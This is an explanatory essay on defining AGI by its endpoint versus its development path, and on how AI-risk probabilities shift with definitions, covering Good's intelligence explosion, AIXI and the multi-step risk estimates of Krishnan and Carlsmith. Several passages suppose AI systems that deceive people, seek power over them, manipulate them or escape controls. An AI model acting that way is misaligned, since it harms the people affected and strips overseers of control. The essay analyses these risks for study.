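# Defining AGI by its endpoint, and path dependence as another way to reason about advanced AI risk

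## The argument against defining AGI by its endpoint

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning, calculating and learning something new. Like an office temp, an AGI could take over the accounts one day, a contract dispute the next, and then a booking system that nobody had explained to it, and do each about as well as the person who normally does that job. A chess program that beats every human is not an AGI, because it can only play chess.

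The ambition to build AGI is older than the term. In 1970, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Mark Gubrud first wrote of "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article about military technology. Shane Legg, later a founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined the phrase independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), and it became the title of a book that Ben Goertzel co-edited. For years the term appeared mostly in technical papers. Building AGI is now the declared aim of some of the world's richest companies, and George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning "has slipped" along the way.

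Definitions of AGI have shifted over time, but most still describe what the finished machine can do. Critics think this is a poor basis for reasoning about risk because the resulting probability estimates vary widely with the wording. They think it would be better to study how the technology develops and how early choices shape later ones.

### Endpoints, paths and probabilities

An endpoint definition describes what a technology can eventually do and leaves out how it gets there. Similarly, a driving test checks whether candidates can drive, regardless of how they learned.

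The endpoint definition omits the trajectory, which is the sequence of systems, uses and decisions through which AI develops. A house that one family extends over forty years also has a trajectory. The family might add a kitchen, then a loft, then a bathroom where the pipes happened to be, and the floor plan makes little sense to anyone who doesn't know that history.

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. When people start crossing a grassy field that has no path, the first few flatten a line through the grass, and later walkers follow it because it is easier to walk on. Within a year there is a track, with a bend where someone once avoided a puddle. If the council then paves the track, bend and all, the result is lock-in, a state that a process can leave only with great difficulty or not at all. The opposite of path dependence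 is convergence, where different sequences of events lead to much the same outcome. If a stream with a single bridge ran through the field, the track would lead to the bridge no matter who walked first.

Two notions from probability theory complete the kit. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A on the assumption that B happens:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

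Suppose a railway cancels a commuter's train on 5 workdays out of 100, and on 4 of those 5 days the commuter gets to work late. The probability of lateness given a cancellation is 4/5, or 80%, even though a cancellation makes the commuter late on only 4% of all days. Claims about AI risk have the same structure:

P(AGI and catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe | AGI)

Both factors on the right depend on what "AGI" means. A higher threshold for AGI makes it less likely but increases the damage it could do if someone built it. Two people who agree about every fact can still report very different numbers because they use different thresholds.

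Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a 1-in-200 chance of winning £100 has an expected value of 50p, so it is a bad buy at £1. But the size of the prize matters as much as the odds. A one-in-a-million chance of £10 million has an expected value of £10, and if the organisers can raise the prize without limit, they can raise the expected value above the ticket's price for any nonzero chance of winning.

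### The argument in five steps

No single author sets out the whole argument. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. People specify AGI by its final abilities.
2. They state no upper limit to those abilities and no route by which anyone would reach them.
3. Evidence from existing systems therefore hardly bears on AGI, and answers to questions about it drift towards "certain" or "impossible".
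4. When the stakes are unlimited too, tiny probabilities dominate decisions.
5. So one should analyse the path instead: which systems come next, who uses them and for what, and which early choices will be hard to undo.

Few dispute that people define AGI by its final abilities. *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to AI as an extinction threat, describes the leading companies' stated goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can do. *Position*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), reviews nine earlier definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and finds that most of them concern what an AGI can accomplish. It makes this focus the first of six principles for any good definition.

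Julian Togelius, who has written a book on AGI, makes the complaint about missing limits plainly in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025). He takes the idea of a system that can do everything and asks what "everything" is. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about AGI*, calls AGI a thought experiment and warns against defining something into existence or certainty. Rohit Krishnan, in Strange Loop Canon's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, compares worrying about AGI to an anthropology of a species that does not exist yet.

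Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are a well-known example of the "certain" end of the range. They hold that if anyone builds a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in most or all domains) with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In *Counting arguments and AI*, segyges quotes this sentence from their book under the heading "Inevitable AI Doom", which is not quite fair because the claim is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares put P(catastrophe | superintelligence) near 1 but leave open whether anyone will build a superintelligence. Their claim also specifies the methods used, so it takes some account of the route.

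The step about tiny probabilities dates back at least to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for betting on God because the reward would be infinite.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, want people who study the path to look at AI's slow spread through the economy. Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, wants them to name concrete milestones. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) takes the word "path" more literally than most. It examines OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as separate pathways, and has a section on "pathways not followed".

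These writers do not all hold the same position, and someone can accept one step of the argument but reject the next. Toner still finds the term "superintelligence" useful, though it clearly describes an endpoint. Krishnan goes on to estimate the probability of something that supposedly does not exist enough to study.

### Three complaints that people run together

The complaint that AGI is badly defined can mean three different things. The definition may be too vague for anyone to tell which systems satisfy it. It may be unbounded, with no stated upper limit to the abilities it covers. Or it may leave out the route by which AGI is reached. These faults are independent, so fixing one doesn't fix the others.

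The most familiar objection is that endpoint definitions are vague. Morris and colleagues ask which tasks and which people are meant by "a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do". Forecasters also use competing definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists, among others, systems that would be no worse than an ordinary person in most occupations, and systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. A machine might well meet the second definition without being able to work as a nurse. The differences between such definitions matter because AI abilities don't all improve together. AI ability is jagged, far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, gives this as a reason to doubt that AGI will be the next big breakthrough, according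 to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026).

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test. No test for AGI is generally accepted, but there are candidates. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, places a system in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the goals. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The test's makers caution that a saturated score would not prove AGI.

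In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call AGI a "vague signifier" that helps technology companies raise money and avoid accountability while presenting the goal as inevitable. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a more formal argument. It treats "is an AGI" as a relation, like "is taller than", so the claim that a system is AGI has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the distribution of tasks, the method of evaluation and the resources allowed. On this account, "strong claims of AGI" that leave these unspecified are undefined rather than false.

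Endpoint definitions can be made much less vague, however. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed" the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's mental skills, and provides a test. The test adapts those that psychologists use on people and covers ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

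This is an endpoint definition, and evidence from existing systems bears on it directly. The third step of the argument fails against it. So whoever wants to use the argument has to aim it at definitions of a particular kind and cannot aim it at endpoints as such. (Bengio, incidentally, is one of the co-authors, four months before the interview in which AGI looked so doubtful.)

The Hendrycks definition sets a minimum but no maximum, because it requires a system to "match or exceed" a stated level. A system that barely reaches 100% qualifies, and so does a superintelligence. Someone who asks how dangerous "AGI" would be therefore hasn't specified which of these they mean, and the answers might be very different. Morris and colleagues address this by dividing the range into levels. Their "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, "Expert"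 starts at the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" at the 99th, and a system that outperforms all humans counts as superintelligence. A question about Expert AGI is more specific, but even these levels are minimum scores, and a system may be far better at some tasks than its level suggests.

A limit also gives people something to bet on, but a definition with a limit can still be vague. A discussion page on the blog Astral Codex Ten includes a definition of AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, along with a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027. A reader there tried to settle the terms of a bet on the replacement of knowledge workers, and had difficulty with whether to count every job or every type of job, what it means to "replace" a worker, and whether the money should go into escrow.

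Some arguments about risk don't depend on unlimited abilities either. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* treats existential risk from AI (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) as a serious concern, and argues that the "sci-fi" elements in common scenarios put many people off. Bengio thinks dangerous capabilities may already exist. If so, researchers can assess the danger by testing today's systems, whether or not any of them counts as AGI.

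The complaint that people most often misplace is that endpoint definitions leave out the route to AGI, meaning the history of its development. When Morris and colleagues ask for "capabilities, not processes", they mean inner workings by "processes", such as whether a machine thinks as humans do or is conscious, and not its development history. They are rather sympathetic to the critics about that history. Their sixth principle is to focus on the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint, using levels like those engineers use for self-driving cars, with particular risks attached to each level. They also note that the order in which skills arrive may matter for safety, for example if a system acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

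Even so, a scale of levels measures how capable a system is and records very little about how it became capable. Two systems that reach "Competent AGI" get the same grade even if they were trained differently, built by different companies and put to different uses. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own scheme, which measures what a system can do. They leave it to others to measure its propensities, meaning what it will tend to do, such as how readily it takes risks or how well its behaviour fits human values. If a system's history has lasting effects, its propensities are a likely place to find them, and a score for ability would miss them.

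### Why endpoints are hard to do without

One objection is that endpoints are a normal way to define goals, and often a good one. On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely "before this decade is out", but he did not say how to get there. *Enchanted Rendezvous*, a monograph on how the route came about, opens with the speech. NASA's *60 years ago* describes three options that managers then considered: flying a large spacecraft directly from Earth to the Moon's surface and back, assembling that spacecraft in Earth orbit first, or sending a small lander to the surface while the main craft waited in lunar orbit for it to return. The goal was clear throughout, even though NASA did not announce its choice of the small lander until July 1962, more than a year after the speech.

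The endpoint also allowed NASA to choose between its options, since each had advantages and disadvantages only as a way of getting a man to the Moon and back within the decade. Likewise, a path in AI can be judged only by where it may lead, so anyone who calls an early decision dangerous must have a later state of affairs in mind and should describe it. Even advocates of a different path seem to need the destination. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues for many specialised systems working together instead of pursuing AGI through ever larger models, yet it keeps AGI as "a useful reference point" for the breadth those systems should jointly reach.

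Critics can partly answer the Moon landing example. The goal was bounded, anyone with a television could see whether NASA had met it, and the engineers knew the distance, whereas in AI, as Evans remarks, nobody knows how far away the Moon is. This is a fair defense of the complaints about vagueness and missing limits, but not of the complaint about the missing route, because Kennedy's goal also lacked a route and was no worse as a goal. To support that complaint, critics have to show that the route changes where AI ends up. If the possible routes converge, like the walkers heading for the one bridge, an endpoint definition can ignore them and lose little.

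## Good's ultraintelligent machine and AIXI as definitions with no upper limit

The best-known definition with no upper limit comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". To qualify, a machine would have to be much better at physics than the best physicist and much better at chess than the world champion. The Hendrycks definition also sets only a minimum.

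Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Many people now use the paper's main argument as a reason not to hurry.

### From the definition to the explosion

Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out this condition, but *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes it.

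The first step works if people built the first machine. A machine that designs better than its designers can improve on their best work, which is the machine itself, unless no better machine is possible. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, as long as it is a better designer than the one before. But this argument doesn't show how big the improvements will be or how long each will take. A sprinter who takes 0.4 seconds off a personal best one year, 0.2 the next and 0.1 the year after, and goes on halving, gets faster every year but never improves by more than 0.8 seconds in total.

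The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord works out what it would take for ability to become infinite by a fixed date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats self-improvement as a series of rounds. In round n, the AI's ability grows by ΔA(n), and the round takes time T(n). Ability becomes infinite by a fixed date only if both of these are true:

- ΔA(1) + ΔA(2) + ΔA(3) + … grows without limit
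- T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … stays finite

The sprinter fails the first condition, but a process that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985 meets both. Suppose AI programs do the research that makes computers faster, so that each doubling of computer speed lets the programs work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

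But if a round can never take less than a week, only about 52 fit into a year, and the AI's ability at the end of that year is still finite. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. Ability might still grow faster than exponentially, but it would never become infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity, since most expect their models to stop matching reality before that point. Good's explosion doesn't require infinite ability, because growth that levelled off at a thousand times human ability would still leave human intelligence far behind.

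### AIXI and the top of the scale

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to say exactly what lies at the top of the scale that Good left open. Their measure from 2007, universal intelligence, gives a score to an agent, meaning anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards. Whatever the agent acts in is its environment, which could be a game of noughts and crosses, a stock market or a kitchen. The score adds up how well the agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

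Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

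Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that can expect rewards of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 in them scores 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.575. An all-rounder that can expect 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 scores higher, at 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, even though it does worse in the environment that has the largest weight.

The full sum has infinitely many terms, but it has a maximum, and no agent can score more than 1. This is because no reward exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. The limit on the weights follows from Kraft's inequality, a standard theorem, because Legg and Hutter use a code in which no program is the beginning of another.

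AIXI is Hutter's name for the agent with the highest possible score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, explains how it works. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible and giving simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Then it picks the action with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards as well as the next one. It explores when exploring is likely to increase its later rewards. A specialized agent can score higher in a particular environment, but no agent has a higher average score across all the environments when simpler ones are given more weight.

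No computer can run AIXI. Running it would require working out what every possible program does, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine even whether a given program will ever stop. Real programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more computing power, though the simplest versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for each small gain. No real program can reach the best possible score, but that score is still finite, so a definition can leave an agent's resources unlimited without describing anything infinite.

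A limit on the score doesn't limit what an agent could do to the world, though. Two students who both get 100% on an exam may know very different amounts. Nobody knows what an extra 0.01 of universal intelligence would let a system do, or what a person would score. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity.

AIXI also can't represent itself as a machine in a building with a power cable, because it is uncomputable and so isn't part of any of the computable environments it considers. Genewein and colleagues point to a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses this. Anyone who reasons from AIXI to the risks of real AI still has to specify who built the machine and for what purpose, and who can switch it off.

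### Physical limits and chaos

Genewein and colleagues place superintelligence between people and AIXI. They describe it as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. They chose 2010 technology so that the experts couldn't build a superintelligence and hand it the problem. This definition sets another minimum, but the report also describes what no real system could do.

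Some of these limits come from physics. Signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing information takes energy. Others come from logic and mathematics, which contain problems that no program can solve. Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately enough have to be carried out, and a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter who designed it. Building things also takes time, energy and materials, and no measurement is perfectly precise.

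These limits rule out omnipotence, but they are so loose that they may not matter in practice. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to tell from the limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate.

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson look for a tighter limit in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. Some systems are chaotic, meaning that small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess from historical averages. If errors double every day, making the measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only ten days. Eventually even uncertainty about atoms grows large enough to spoil the forecast. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for the same reason, which might make it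 harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people.

Several readers objected in the comments. People deal with the weather by both forecasting it and preparing for whatever comes, and an expert pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its path is hardest to predict. People also manipulate one another all the time without being able to predict each other's exact actions. One reader imagined an AI that could imitate ten trillion unusually clever people, each working at a hundred times human speed. It wouldn't be omniscient, but it would be far more capable than humanity.

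These objections are strong. Chaos makes omniscience impossible, but a machine can be dangerous without it. Another commenter found some comfort in the argument, because steering a chaotic system takes constant contact. If a weak superintelligence had to keep nudging people to control them, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to free them from its influence.

### Thorstad's doubts about an explosion

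In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI might approach human intelligence, but doubts that self-improving AI would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. For example, in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the world's population that wrongly predicted it would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

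An earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022), sets out four more objections:

- **Good ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
- **A single bottleneck can hold everything up.** If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the program will never run more than ten times faster.
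- **Resources and physics get in the way.** The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions.
- **More computing power doesn't bring proportionally more intelligence.** The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

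The last objection depends on how one measures intelligence. Thorstad notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But each 400-point gain in rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear gains in ratings are exponential gains in odds. There is no agreed unit of intelligence for deciding which measure matters.

Ideas can get harder to find without slowing progress, provided that AI adds research effort faster than the difficulty grows. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models these two effects, holding the amount of computing hardware and the number of human researchers fixed. For progress to keep accelerating, the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does per unit of computing power must both rise fast enough. Tadepalli estimates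 a rate of return for each. A return above 1 means that each doubling of research effort leads to more than one further doubling.

The estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide margins of error, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. That figure is equally far from Good's view that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and Thorstad's view that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. It may still be too high, because the model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments. The model also treats progress as continuous, so Ord's point about the minimum length of a round applies to it too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also describes the evidence as mixed, but finds it plausible that returns to software research are high enough for an explosion.

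Other critics reply that the danger doesn't depend on such extreme growth. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) distinguish strong and weak versions of the hypothesis, and argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety. Thorstad has softened his position a little. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the 2022 abstract and "undersupported" in the published one.

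If Kirk-Giannini and Davidson are right, people who worry about self-improving AI can drop the assumption of unlimited growth and lose very little of their argument. They would have to say how much growth they expect and how soon, and evidence can bear on both.

### Anselm's proof and the charge of omnipotence

In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury defined God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived. He argued that God must exist, because a being that exists is greater than one that doesn't. Evans thinks many conversations about AGI work in a similar way. In them, people define AGI as equal to humans in every way, then assume that more computing power would make it far more intelligent and that it could break out of any controls. AGI described this way sounds dangerous because the danger is already in the assumptions.

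The comparison fits only in part, because Anselm wanted to prove that God exists, whereas nobody can bring an AGI into existence by defining it. But a definition can settle much of what would happen if somebody built one. If AGI means a machine that can achieve any goal, then no safeguard could contain it, because a machine that could be contained would not be an AGI. This follows from the meaning of the word, so it is not evidence about how well safeguards work. Under this definition, the only open question is what the machine's goals would be.

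Taken literally, this definition also makes P(catastrophe | AGI) undefined. A machine that can achieve any goal is physically and logically impossible, so P(AGI) is zero, and calculating the conditional probability would require dividing by zero.

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that is better than people at every intellectual activity, but his condition that the machine be docile leaves open whether people could control it.

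Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, accuses people who fear AGI of treating it as omnipotent. According to Tess Malone's summary of Mueller (2025), *Artificial General Intelligence*, AI cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own. On this view, specific rules offer better protection, with doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers dealing with AI and copyright.

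It's true that a machine needs power stations and repair crews. But kings have seldom cooked their own dinners, and someone with a telephone and a bank account can get a lot done without leaving the house. Mueller's charge works against anyone who assumes unlimited power. It is much weaker against someone who thinks that an AI with limited power, and plenty of people willing to work for it, could still do enormous harm. (Unlimited power is also different from unlimited stakes. A virus has no intelligence at all, and one could still kill a very large number of people.)

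### Moving the bar

An example with invented figures shows how much a definition can change a risk estimate. Suppose AI causes a catastrophe in 60 of 1,000 equally likely futures, so the total risk is 6%, and the cause in all 60 is an extremely capable system. One forecaster sets a low bar for AGI, which AI meets in 900 of the futures. Another sets a high bar, which AI meets in only 100, including the 60 that end in catastrophe.

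| | Low bar | High bar |
|---|---|---|
| Futures with AGI | 900 | 100 |
| Catastrophes among them | 60 | 60 |
| Risk given AGI | 60/900 = 6.7% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Chance of AGI × risk given AGI | 90% × 6.7% = 6% | 10% × 60% = 6% |

The second forecaster's figure for the risk given AGI is nine times the first's, even though the two agree about what happens in all 1,000 futures. Readers therefore can't compare two such figures without knowing which definition each forecaster used. If a forecaster gradually comes to require more of a system before calling it "AGI", their figure for the risk given AGI will rise even if nothing has become more dangerous.

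The example doesn't show that probabilities about AI are meaningless, since both conditional figures are correct and the total stays at 6% whatever anyone calls AGI. Real forecasters may also disagree about more than words, because two people can use the same bar and still expect different numbers of catastrophes. The example isn't really an argument against missing upper limits, because the two bars differ in their minimums, and adding a maximum to each wouldn't change that.

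A high bar can even be more useful than a low one. For someone deciding whether to switch on an extremely capable system, 60% is the relevant figure, because the 6.7% average includes 800 futures in which nobody ever builds such a system.

But a high bar can also leave out some of the risk. The total is the same in both columns only because every catastrophe involves a system that meets both bars. Suppose instead that 20 of the 60 catastrophes come from systems that meet the low bar but not the high one. The risk given high-bar AGI is then 40/100, or 40%. A forecaster who multiplies that by the 10% chance of high-bar AGI gets 4%, which misses a third of the catastrophes.

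## AI risk estimated by multiplying steps

Multiplying the chance of AGI by the risk given AGI takes two steps, but some forecasters use many more. They divide the path to a catastrophe, or to AGI itself, into a series of conditions, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the results. Readers can then dispute individual conditions and substitute their own estimates. But the product is very sensitive to how the conditions depend on one another, and a definition of AGI with no upper limit makes nearly all of them interdependent.

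### Krishnan's "Strange equation"

In 1961 the astrophysicist Frank Drake needed an agenda for a meeting about detecting extraterrestrial life. Drake listed everything one would have to know, such as how fast stars form and what fraction of them have planets, and realised that multiplying the items together would give the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. In December 2022 Rohit Krishnan tried the same with dangerous AI in Strange Loop Canon:

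Scary AI = I × A1 × A2 × U1 × U2 × A3 × S × D × F

The nine factors are the probabilities that an AI:

- has real intelligence (I)
- is agentic, with goals of its own that it acts on (A1)
- can act successfully in the world (A2)
- is uncontrollable (U1)
- is unique, with no rival AIs (U2)
- has an alien morality (A3)
- improves itself (S)
- deceives people (D)
- develops fast (F)

Krishnan thinks people would probably be safe if any one of these were missing. If an AI couldn't deceive anyone, for example, people would see what it was doing and switch it off. If it developed slowly, they would have time to test and correct it.

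Krishnan then filled in some numbers, joking that a wonky essay needs made-up figures. One reader quoted the result as 0.2458% and found it far too confident. Multiplying nine probabilities of about 51% gives that result, so a forecaster can reach it without thinking any single condition is unlikely.

The calculation treats the factors as independent, meaning that whether one holds does not change the probability of the others. Krishnan's reason is that an AI could improve itself without being fast, or deceive people without being uncontrollable. But this shows only that one factor can hold without another, which can also happen when factors are correlated. For example, some tall people weigh very little even though height and weight are correlated.

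Other passages in the post suggest that some of the factors are strongly connected. Krishnan doubts that an incredibly smart entity could lack agency, and writes that "you can't have a sufficiently capable AI that's also controllable". If both are right, a sufficiently intelligent AI would also have agency and be uncontrollable, so only seven of the nine factors would lower the estimate. At 50% each, seven factors give 0.8%, four times as much as nine.

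Krishnan makes an exception for extreme systems, because "at the extremes all correlations go to 1". This is a lesson from finance, where investments that normally rise and fall separately can all fall together in a crash. The equation therefore covers only "smart enough AI", not a hypothetical AI clever enough to invent warp drives and time travel.

### Carlsmith's six premises and a forecast for 2043

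In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the probability of each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
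|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of those in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
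| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. Carlsmith warned in the report that this figure was unstable. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's own central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) applies the method to the arrival of AGI rather than its dangers. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do almost any paid work for no more than a person would charge. Five of the paper's ten steps are technical: finding the algorithms (60%), getting AI to learn faster than people (40%), running it for under $25 an hour (16%), making good cheap robots (60%), and producing enough chips and electricity (46%). The other five are avoiding delays past 2043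 caused by regulation (70%), AI itself (90%), war (70%), a pandemic (90%), or a depression (95%).

The probabilities of all ten steps multiply to 0.4%. Without wars, pandemics or other interruptions, the estimate would still be only 1.1%, the product of the technical steps alone.

### Which steps AI has since passed

AI has passed some of the steps in these three estimates since they were made. Carlsmith's premise about feasibility looks largely met, more than forty years before its deadline. AI agents at OpenAI complete research tasks that take hours, according to Fortune (2026). But AI's abilities are uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

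The incentives are clear from how much AI OpenAI's researchers use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the top tenth of users among them use more than $7,000 of AI a day at list prices. Across the research organisation, agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour.

Setting Carlsmith's first two premises to 100% raises the total from 5% to about 10%. When Carlsmith gave 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems, he took into account that fifty years is a long time to make progress. If the systems arrive decades early, researchers lose most of that time, so the 40% should probably rise too, which would raise the total further. The later premises remain open, since no AI has done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power.

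The picture is more mixed for Krishnan's list. In 2022 Krishnan described ChatGPT as entirely reactive. Today's agents plan and carry out long tasks, but it is less clear whether they have goals of their own. On deception, Krishnan's own post mentions an AI that bluffed human opponents in the board game Diplomacy. Self-improvement is partly here. OpenAI's agents help build its next models, but according to Fortune, people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. People also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

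Development has been fast. *METR Time Horizons* measures the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In early 2026 it estimated that this length was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. At tenfold a year, the length doubles about every 3.6 months.

The uniqueness factor has moved in the opposite direction. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the leading American companies only zero to two months apart. By Krishnan's reasoning, this makes the world safer because rivals restrain one another. But such close competition may also leave each company less time for caution, an effect the equation doesn't include.

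Chip production is the step in the 2043 forecast that has advanced most clearly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, or more than tripling each year. Cost is harder to judge. OpenAI's heaviest users run $7,000 worth of agents a day at list prices. To meet the paper's price of $25 an hour, those agents would need to do 280 hours of human work, or about seven working weeks, every day. However, OpenAI itself probably pays less than list prices, and its researchers cost far more than $25 an hour.

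Algorithms have also improved faster than some forecasters expected. A comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of forecasts that used the human brain to estimate how much computing AGI needs. Those forecasts assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. The 2043 forecast also bases its estimate on the brain, so its 16% for cost is especially vulnerable to this kind of mistake.

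### One cause behind all nine steps

Nine independent steps at 50% each have a 0.2% chance of all holding, or about 1 in 500. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that someone builds a system so capable that every step holds automatically. In the other 90% of cases the steps are independent, as before. The total is then:

10% × 100% + 90% × 0.2% ≈ 10%

| Probability of each step | All nine, if independent | All nine, with a 10% chance of the extreme system |
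|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 80% | 13% | 22% |
| 90% | 39% | 45% |

In the top row, the total rises about fiftyfold, but the probability of any single step rises only from 50% to 55%. A forecaster who looked at the steps one by one would hardly notice the difference. Multiplying nine probabilities of 55% as if the steps were independent would give 0.5%, about a twentieth of the correct total.

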